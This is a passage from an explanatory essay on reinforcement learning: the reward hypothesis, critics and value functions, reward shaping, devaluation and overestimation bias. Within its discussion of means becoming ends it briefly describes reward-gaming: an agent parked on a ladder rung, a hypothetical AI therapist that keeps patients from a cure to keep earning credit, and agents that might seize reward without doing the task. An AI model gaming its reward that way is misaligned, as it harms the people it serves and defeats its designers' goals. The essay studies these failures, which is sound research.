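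Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Since outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also have to cover gambles over histories. The researchers proved that a reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

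1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the preferences rank one above the other or rate them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both A and B does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
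5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in how good they are by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on the step, but not on the histories.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that a number u can represent how good each history is. The fifth allows that number to build up one step at a time:

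u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, and r(t) is the reward for the step. This has the same form as the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Without the fifth condition, one could still call each change in u a reward, but that reward could depend on everything that happened before.

Some ordinary goals violate these conditions. For example, a delivery robot's goal might be to earn as much as possible without a negative expected energy balance. Plan A earns 1 and has an energy balance of 0. Plan B earns 2 but has an energy balance of −1, so A is better. Plan C earns nothing and has an energy balance of +1. An equal chance of A or C earns 0.5 on average, while an equal chance of B or C earns 1 on average and has an expected energy balance of 0. Both mixtures meet the energy constraint, so the one with B is better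 even though A is better than B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar case and conclude that goals with such constraints do not always fit the hypothesis.

A strong dislike of risk can violate the fifth condition. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 at random and then choose whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If its goal penalises variation in its total heavily enough, it should choose 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express this goal, but one that also depends on the first amount can. Many apparent counterexamples therefore depend on how much information the reward function is given.

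Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the preferences belong to a designer and not to the agent. The theorem shows that a designer whose goal meets the conditions can write a reward that expresses it, but not that a network trained on that reward will adopt the goal. Turner could therefore accept the theorem and still place the trained agent's goals in its policy.

The theorem also does not mean that every reward in use expresses its designer's goal, as the robot's reward for approaching its target shows.

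### When means become ends

Reward applies only to ends, while value also applies to means, which is another difference that bears on where the goals are. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. The player can assign a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward because it matters only as a means of winning, but a value function will usually rate a position with the queen more highly than the same position without it.

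Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked what happens when someone mixes the two. They consider a proxy reward r̂ that should match the true reward r but partly reflects the value function V. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β (beta) above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not affect which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.03, the proxy is 97 percent reward and 3 percent value.

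Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The objective is to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting. Value here means the total amount by which future rewards exceed the best achievable average.

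With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to always try to move on. A full round lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. The values below follow from this, with the common state's value set to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
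| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The proxy looks almost the same as the true reward, except that the instrumental goal has a reward of 1.94 instead of −1. For an agent that maximises the proxy, a full round brings 1.94 + 99.97 = 101.91 over 102 steps, or about 1.00 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal brings 1.94 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

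Slight conflation is enough for two reasons. The instrumental goal is one step away from the large reward, so its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's, and even 3 percent of that value outweighs the penalty for being there. The agent can also collect the small proxy reward at every step, but the large reward only once in 102 steps.

With these numbers, the agent's behaviour changes at a β of about 0.02. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large, so it falls as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach again. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the threshold is about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, the agent gets stuck once M is large enough and ε small enough.

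Conflation can arise when a system learns its reward function from human choices. A common method is to show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the one with more reward. But people may also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the example above, staying at the instrumental goal would then earn about 97 per step, compared with about 1.9 for a full round.

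Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent learned from a reward function based on human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded it for being in a promising position.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward function gives it credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time, which is a step towards recovery. A cured patient leaves and earns it no more credit, so the therapist might keep asking for short periods of restraint and never work up to the longer ones that a cure requires.

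The mathematical result covers only the three-state example. The researchers expect the problem to occur more widely, wherever a large reward is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. They acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation and leave a more general theorem to future work.

Value estimates cause this trouble when an agent collects them as if they were reward, but not when it uses them as forecasts. For example, an agent with the correct values at the instrumental goal can stay in a state worth 97.06 or move to one worth 99.03. The immediate reward is −1 either way, so it moves.

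Anyone who infers an agent's goals from its critic can make the same mistake, because value estimates alone do not separate ends from means. A high estimate for the top of the ladder may mean that the agent wants to be there, or only that it expects to reach the key from there. In the corridor, C had the highest value, and D, the destination, had a value of 0.

### Three meanings of reward

So far, "reward" has meant the number that the agent receives. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher De Font-Reaulx questions whether an agent pursues that number. He asks what the reward function corresponds to in people. That counterpart should, it seems, be simple enough to act as an innate training signal and also be what a person is ultimately trying to obtain. He considers three answers.

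The first view is that reward is the innate signal that food, sex and injury trigger. This view fits temporal-difference (TD) learning well. But it implies that people pursue science or love only to get such signals, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them.

The second view is that reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This is closer to how people explain their own actions, but it has difficulty explaining where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, that learning needs a target, and the goals were supposed to be the target.

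De Font-Reaulx prefers a third answer, that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate. They provide information about basic value much as light on the retina provides information about distance. An artificially produced signal is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. Other information can also change the estimate, so a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. He does not claim that basic value exists in the world. People could understand a man who devoted his life to holiness, for example, even if nothing were holy.

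The choice between these meanings changes what a critic's estimate is about:

| Reward is | An accurate critic forecasts | An artificial signal is |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | Future signals | As good as any other |
| The satisfaction of acquired goals | How well the agent will meet its goals | Worthless, unless the agent wants the signal |
| Evidence of basic value | Future basic value | Misleading |

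On the third meaning, a critic could predict every future signal correctly and still be wrong. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary TD learning finds the right values if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically misleading. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

The proposal is about people and animals, and it needs an agent that can question its own rewards, which a standard critic cannot do. Suppose a bug in a game gives an agent 1 point per step for standing in a corner. With γ at 0.99, the critic's estimate of the value of staying there will climb towards 100, and nothing in the TD update will mark those points as false. The signal is the only sense of "reward" that such an agent's training uses.

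### Where the views disagree

Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "goal". The rest depends on facts about particular agents:

1. **Does the critic forecast reward, or something that merely accompanied it in training?** On the reward view, any difference between the estimate and the true expected return is an error. On the critic view, a lasting difference is part of what the agent wants.
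2. **How large are the critic's errors, and does the agent act on them?** If an agent seeks out whatever its critic overrates, the estimate describes its behaviour better than the reward does.
3. **Does changing the critic change what a trained agent does?** The critic view predicts that it will in an agent that consults its critic when choosing actions. The policy view predicts no effect if the policy acts alone and its weights stay the same.
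4. **Do the critic and the policy generalize in the same way?** If they come apart in unfamiliar situations, reading the critic could give a false picture of what the agent will pursue.
5. **Does the policy contain value estimates of its own?** Gwern's example suggests that it can. An agent might then have goals that resemble a critic's estimates but are absent from the critic that trained it.
6. **Does an agent still pursue a means once it no longer leads to the end?** If it does, the means has become a goal in its own right. If it stops as soon as it learns of the change, the high value was only a forecast.
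7. **Would the agent take the reward without the task?** Turner predicts that ordinary training will not produce agents that reliably do. Herd expects capable agents that plan ahead to optimize for reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

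## What a temporal-difference estimate encodes

Even when a critic's estimates equal the true expected returns, each estimate combines the effects of what earns reward, how the world works and how the agent behaves. The estimate is a single number, so it does not show how much each of these contributed.

### Three ingredients in one number

In the corridor, state B has a value of 0.9 for the agent that always steps right and about 0.52 for the agent that moves at random. For the first agent, doubling the reward for entering D would raise the value of B to 1.8, and adding one more state before D would lower it to 0.81. Someone who saw only that the value had fallen from 0.9 to 0.81 could not tell whether the corridor had grown longer or the reward had shrunk from 1 to 0.9.

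On paper, the ingredients come apart. A method called the successor representation writes the value of a state as a sum over all the states the agent may visit:

V(s) = M(s, A) r(A) + M(s, B) r(B) + …

M(s, A) is the expected number of visits to A from now on, with later visits discounted, and r(A) is the average reward for the step the agent takes from A. For an agent that starts in A and always steps right, the discounted visits to A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the rewards for the steps from those states are 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results gives V(A) = 0.81, and a standard critic outputs only this sum. The visits depend on the world, the policy and the discount, while the reward function affects the sum only through r.

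*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that much of that total can be knowledge about the world. In a deterministic maze where only the goal gives a reward, an accurate critic encodes how far each place is from the goal. Its Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer, but they may not show where the action leads, because equally distant places have the same value. Training on several goals narrows down where the action leads, since two places equally far from one goal usually differ in their distance from another.

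The P-learning algorithm takes an agent's Q-values, policy and rewards as given and adjusts a model of the world until the Bellman equation holds. For a simulated two-jointed arm that had learned to reach four points, the Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. In another task, a car had to get up a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the critics encoded nearly the same model of the world despite having learned from different goals.

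### The same rewards, two sets of values

The agent's behaviour can change its values a great deal, even when the rewards and the world stay the same. A standard example is cliff walking, which Gym provides as a test environment, *Cliff Walking*, on a board with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, so the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff, has a return of −13.

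Suppose two agents learn this task, and each makes a random move one time in ten in order to explore. One uses Q-learning and the other uses SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. They differ only in their training targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning estimates the return an agent would get if it made no random moves after the current step, whereas SARSA's estimate includes the effect of the random moves the agent actually makes.

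This makes a large difference on the edge. A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so an agent in a cell above the cliff steps off with a probability of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Its expected reward for the next step is 0.975 × (−1) + 0.025 × (−100), or about −3.5, compared with −1 for an agent that never slips. Over ten such cells, the chance of a fall is roughly 22 percent. A detour through the top row takes only four more steps than the shortest route.

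SARSA learns to take a detour, while Q-learning learns to walk along the cliff edge. The edge is the best route for an agent that no longer explores. As long as both agents keep exploring, the Q-learning agent collects less reward because it sometimes falls.

Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2021) show the same effect on a smaller grid with a reward of 10 in one place and −100 in another. After 40 million iterations, the Q-learning estimates on the slide ranged from 17.5 to 26.8 and the SARSA estimates from 6.8 to 15.6.

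In the cliff task, the SARSA critic assigns low values to states near the edge because the agent's random moves sometimes take it off the cliff. These values would rise if random moves became rarer. The reward function contains no penalty for being near the edge, so someone who looked only at the critic might wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes being there.

### Subtracting the future

If the value of the future hides the reward, one remedy is to subtract it. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

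r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

The average is over the states the action might lead to. V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state if the critic describes the best achievable behaviour, and the average Q-value under the policy if the critic describes a particular policy.

In the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and an agent that always steps right, the subtraction gives:

| Step | Q | Discounted value of the next state | Recovered reward |
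|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| C to D | 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 |

B and C have high values only because they lead towards D, and the goal becomes visible only after the subtraction. The same calculation explains the cliff example. For a step along the edge, the SARSA critic's Q-value minus the value of the next cell is −1, the same as for a step anywhere else.

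In principle, then, an accurate critic contains the whole reward function. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one when the policy, the dynamics and a discount below 1 are fixed. The Q-function determines only the average reward for an action, so a step that gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise looks the same as one that always gives 0.5.

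### What the subtraction needs

The subtraction requires knowing where each action leads. In the corridor, stepping right from B has a Q-value of 0.9 because it leads to a state with a value of 1. An exit that gave a reward of 0.9 immediately and ended the episode would have the same Q-value, and nobody could tell the two apart without knowing the dynamics.

Recovering the rewards also requires the right discount. With γ wrongly set to 1 in the corridor, the recovered rewards would be −0.09, −0.1 and 1, and the agent would appear to be penalized slightly for each of the first two steps. If the critic estimates only V, the observer must also know the policy. For the agent that moves at random, the values of A, B and C are about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. An observer who assumed that this agent always steps right would recover rewards of about −0.04, −0.14 and 0.74, and would again infer penalties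 that do not exist.

Finally, the critic has to be consistent with itself, meaning that its estimates for neighbouring states satisfy the Bellman equation. After two passes through the corridor, the estimates for A, B and C were 0, 0.9 and 1. Subtracting at that point gives a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81 for the step from A to B. In a deterministic world like this one, the recovered reward is always the true reward minus the TD error that remains:

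r̂ = r − δ

Nothing in the calculation shows when this happens. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that any continuous Q-function, however it was produced, is the optimal Q-function for the reward that the subtraction returns. A critic with many errors is therefore still optimal for some other reward. The mathematics does not show whether that reward is an error or the agent's current goal; that depends on how the agent behaves.

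### Shaping changes the values but not the best policy

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, as with the robot that earns reward for approaching its target, but these rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for each step right and loses nothing for stepping left. From B, going straight to D is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Moving back and forth between B and C forever is worth about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches D.

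Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses any function Φ (phi) of the state, called a potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential brings a bonus, but moving back takes it away again, apart from the effect of discounting. Along any path, the extra rewards cancel one another except for the starting term:

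γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ ( γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the potential, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state after s. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, this lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The ranking of the actions, their advantages and the best policy stay the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than multiplying it by a positive constant or shifting it can make a worse policy look best in some environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

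A potential can even reverse the order of the values. In the corridor, take Φ to be −1 in A, 0 in B, 0.5 in C and 0 in D:

| State | Original value | Potential | Value after shaping | Shaped reward for stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | −1 | 1.81 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A now has the highest value and C the lowest, but the agent should still step right everywhere. Stepping left in B has the same advantage as before, −0.171. If the designer instead set the potential equal to the original values, every state would have a value of 0 under the best policy, which would still be to step right.

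Wiewiora (2011) proved that raising a learner's initial Q-values by the potential produces the same updates as adding the shaping rewards, so shaping does not require changing the reward. The two critics differ by the potential throughout training. If the agents choose actions only by comparing Q-values within a state, they also behave identically. Two agents can therefore have the same history and behaviour while their critics rank states differently.

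The subtraction does not remove this ambiguity. For the shaped critic in the table, it returns rewards of 1, 0.45 and 0.5, which are the rewards that agent received. Someone reading them would think that leaving A mattered most. Methods that infer a critic from behaviour also face this ambiguity, because behaviour does not determine how high the values in each state should be. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that has to calibrate an offset in each state before it subtracts. It does this using absorbing states, which the agent never leaves and whose value is known to be 0.

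*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. Any of the shaped rewards can be used to predict what an optimal agent will do, but each may imply a different answer about which states the agent is trying to reach.

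### When the outcome loses its worth

Animal psychologists can test whether behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the outcome.

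The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less, even though pressing had never made them ill. The simplest explanation is that they knew the lever produced this food, knew the food was now bad, and combined the two.

An ordinary TD learner would fail the test. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes its estimates as cached values, which summarise how much reward an action has led to in the long run but don't record what the reward was. If pressing the lever has a Q-value of 1, spoiling the pellets elsewhere leaves it at 1. The estimate falls only after the learner presses the lever again and experiences the consequences.

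Something similar would happen in the corridor if D stopped giving a reward. With a step size of 1, the first pass lowers V(C) to 0, the second lowers V(B) and the third lowers V(A). Until the third pass, the critic's estimate for A stays at 0.81.

Rats sometimes behave like this too. In a later experiment, Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500. The aversion sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it adjusts to such a change in the reward's value, and habitual if it doesn't. By their definition, an agent that acts on cached values alone is acting out of habit, even if its actions serve its designer's goal well.

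Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has two systems for estimating an action's value and relies on whichever is more certain. One caches values, and the other searches through a tree of possible consequences. Searching makes better use of scarce experience because a new fact affects every estimate at once, but each step of the search adds some error. Cached values take longer to learn but are easy to recall.

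In the simulations, the cache came to control a well-practised lever press, which was two steps from the food. The search still controlled the last step, entering the food tray. It also controlled pressing when there were two actions and two foods, because the animal then had less experience of each. Experiments with rats show roughly this pattern, although there is less evidence about the last step.

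The division is probably less clean than the two labels suggest. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a study that casts doubt on whether long training produces habits, and Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the two kinds of control as the likely ends of a spectrum. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found both influences in people's choices and in the brain signals that usually stand for the TD error, so even the brain's nearest equivalent of a critic may not rely on cached values alone.

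### How a model-based agent differs

An agent with a model of the world can store what each outcome is worth separately from how to reach it. If it learned that D no longer gives a reward, it would change one number and recompute the rest, so the values of A, B and C would all fall to 0 before it took another step.

Planning does not guarantee this, because many planning agents search only a short way ahead and rely on a critic's cached values beyond that. Suppose chess began to count stalemate as a win for the player who forces it. AlphaZero's search could apply the new rule at once to any stalemate it reached. But its critic learned from games under the old rule, so its estimates for positions leading to stalemate would be wrong until further training corrected them.

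Byrnes's proposed agent would adapt better than a TD learner with cached action values. If candy made the agent in his example ill, TD learning would lower the weight on "eating candy". Every plan to get candy would then score lower, including ways of opening the cabinet that the agent had never tried. But if "picking locks" had gained some weight of its own from past successes, that part of the score would remain.

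### What an accurate critic settles

An accurate critic and its reward function determine each other once the dynamics, policy and discount are known. The reward view is therefore right that such a critic encodes no goal beyond the reward. This rules out the simplest version of the critic view, in which a high value is itself a desire, but not Byrnes's version, which places desires in the worth of outcomes.

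Shaping gives the policy view limited support, because it shows that critics can differ greatly while behaviour stays the same. A description of what an agent does therefore need not mention its critic's values. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that does not use those values. The measure is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A simulated mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

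But a measure of behaviour in one setting can miss what the devaluation test detects. A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it to get food may act identically before the food is spoiled, and so receive the same score, even though they would act differently afterwards.

Devaluation also makes it harder to tell when a means has become an end. An agent that keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped leading to reward may only have an outdated value estimate, which a few more passes through the task would correct. If the agent kept pursuing it after experiencing the change many times, that would be much stronger evidence that the means had become an end.

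## How overestimation bias distorts behaviour

While a critic is still learning, some of its estimates are too high and others too low. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the critic has overrated it, so when an agent picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. This overestimation bias resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

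### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a state offers four actions that are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by a random amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 0.6. It is below 0 only if all four errors are negative, which happens one time in sixteen.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula. With n equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high on average by

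c = ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Two actions give 0.33 when ε is 1, four give 0.6, and the 18 actions of some Atari games give 0.89.

Q-learning puts the highest estimate for the next state into its training target, so the excess moves back to earlier states. With γ at 0.99, one update passes back 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. If the next state's values are already too high by b, and new errors of the same size come on top, the bias becomes

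b ← γ (b + c)

Starting from 0, the estimated return is about 5.7 after ten rounds and 37.7 after a hundred, and it settles at γc / (1 − γ) = 59.4. The true return is 0 because the agent's world contains no reward, and the error grows this large even though no estimate is ever more than 1 away from its own target.

This is close to the worst case because it assumes that every state has four equally good actions, that their errors are independent, and that errors of the same size keep appearing however long the agent learns. There is no bias if one action is so much better than the others that errors cannot change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

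Some bias remains even when the errors are not independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For four actions with errors about as large as in the example, that is 0.33. The bound holds whether the errors come from random rewards, too little data or an unsuitable network. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a direct test in which the researchers added zero-mean noise to the target values, and Q-learning settled above the optimal values.

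### Why the agent prefers what it knows poorly

Overestimation bias changes an agent's behaviour when it is larger for some actions than for others. If it raised every estimate by the same amount, it would do no harm, because the agent only compares actions with one another.

In a standard textbook example, the agent starts by going right or left. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left gives no reward and leads to a side room with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward. These rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is worse on average.

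Suppose the side room has ten actions and the agent averages the rewards it has received from each. After one try of each, the highest average will be about 1.44. After a hundred tries of each, it will still be about 0.05, which is more than the 0 for going right. The highest average typically falls below zero only after roughly 240 tries of each action. In simulations, a Q-learning agent that made one random move in ten strongly preferred left at first. Even in the long run it went left in about 10 percent of episodes, compared with the 5 percent expected from exploration alone.

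*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) reports a more extreme case in roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lost about 5 cents on average, or walk away, which was worth $0. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of every action. With a step size that shrank more slowly, it still valued them at about $9.60. An agent acting on either set of values would always bet rather than walk away.

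Designers sometimes deliberately inflate the values of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. This optimism is meant to fade with experience, but the roulette values were still far too high after 100,000 updates.

Overestimation bias generally pulls an agent towards the actions with the noisiest value estimates, even when those actions are worse. *ADDQ* (2025) traces the noise to inherent randomness in outcomes and gaps in what the agent has learned. Someone watching the roulette agent might conclude that it likes gambling, although nothing in the reward favours gambling.

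Acting on an overestimate also helps to correct it, because the agent tries the action more often and collects evidence that its value is lower. But even small errors can make the agent rank actions wrongly. In a task with a single reward at the end, discounting leaves only small differences between the values of states far from the reward. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions, a path of 60 steps and a final reward of 1, Q-learning should be expected to fail once the errors exceed about 0.009. They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Its learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the less successful networks, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

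### Choosing with one critic and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same noisy numbers select an action and say what it is worth. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two. The agent keeps two sets of Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂, and a coin flip decides which one to update after each step. When it is the turn of Q₁, the target is

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in the next state. If a* came first because of a lucky error in Q₁, there is no reason for Q₂ to contain the same error, since it learned from different experience. In the example with four worthless actions, the Q₂ of the selected action is 0 on average, which is correct.

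The double estimate can be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with errors as before. Q₁ ranks the worse action higher one time in eight, so the Q₂ value of the selected action averages 0.875, although the best action is worth 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.04, so the double estimate has the larger average error here. Van Hasselt proved that when both sets of estimates are unbiased, the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low on average whenever Q₁ might select a worse action.

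In a small grid world with random rewards, Double Q-learning learned clearly better policies than Q-learning, even though its value estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate after 10,000 steps.

Double DQN, the 2015 version for neural networks, selects the action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the earlier copy that DQN already keeps for its targets. It therefore doesn't need to train a second network.

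Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents received. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to the actual returns, and its training was more stable.

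Double DQN's median score was 114.7 percent, against 93.5 percent for DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. The effect varied a lot between games. In *Asterix* the score rose from 70 to 180 percent, but in *Centipede* it fell from 63 to 21 percent. DQN played *Pong* optimally despite slightly overestimating the value of its policy.

Ten years later, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, retested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated action values in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Double DQN evaluates actions with an earlier copy of the network, which is too similar to the current one to give an independent estimate. Their algorithm trains two Q-functions on different samples of experience and uses each to compute the other's targets. It reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved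 the score in 47.

Performance also depended on how much the two Q-functions shared. When they shared all layers except the last, the typical score was 31 percent higher than Double DQN's. With entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the gain was only 23 percent. Giving each separate network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made the agent play substantially worse. Less overestimation therefore does not guarantee better behaviour, partly because the changes that make two critics independent also make them harder to train.

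### When the policy climbs the critic

A robot that sets the force at each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so it cannot compare them all. Many such agents instead use an actor network that outputs one action. Training shifts the actor's weights in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate for that action. This gradually moves the actor's output toward the action with the highest estimate, although the algorithm never explicitly takes a maximum over a list of actions.

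*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that training an actor to follow a critic also causes overestimation. The proof compares two small changes to the actor, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values, which the algorithm does not know. The critic's estimate is higher after the first change, while the true return is higher after the second. So unless the critic underrates the second policy, its estimate for the first must be too high. The error then compounds, because the actor moves towards overrated actions and the critic's next targets use their inflated values.

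Using an earlier copy of the critic helped little, since the actor changes slowly and the two versions are nearly the same. The researchers' algorithm, TD3, instead trains two critics and puts the smaller estimate into the target:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

The average estimates below are for the two small examples, with Q₁ selecting the action and errors between −1 and 1.

| Actions | True best value | Highest Q₁ | Q₂ of the selected action | Smaller of the two |
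|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all worth 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Two, worth 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

TD3 uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, so it tends to underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors, whereas it seeks out overrated ones. The smaller estimate is also lower when the two estimates are noisier, so the agent favours states that its critics agree about over unfamiliar ones. This makes training safer, but the agent could miss a good option because its critics have seen little of it.

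The benefit depended on the task. These are the average returns of four simulated robots, with the rest of TD3 unchanged:

| Robot | Smaller of two critics | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Agents are still trained using the more pessimistic of two critics. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes an agent whose critics predict a distribution of possible returns instead of a single number. Such critics still overestimate, and using the more pessimistic one was crucial for stable training. But according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), critics often disagree strongly when an adversary disturbs the agent during training, and taking the minimum then causes lasting underestimation. The paper's method keeps the minimum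 but penalizes the critics for disagreeing too much.

### Larger groups of critics

An ensemble is a group of critics trained on the same task. Averaging their estimates reduces noise, but *Maxmin Q-learning* points out that the average of finitely many overestimates is still an overestimate. With four independent critics, the bias in the four-action example falls from 0.6 to about 0.3.

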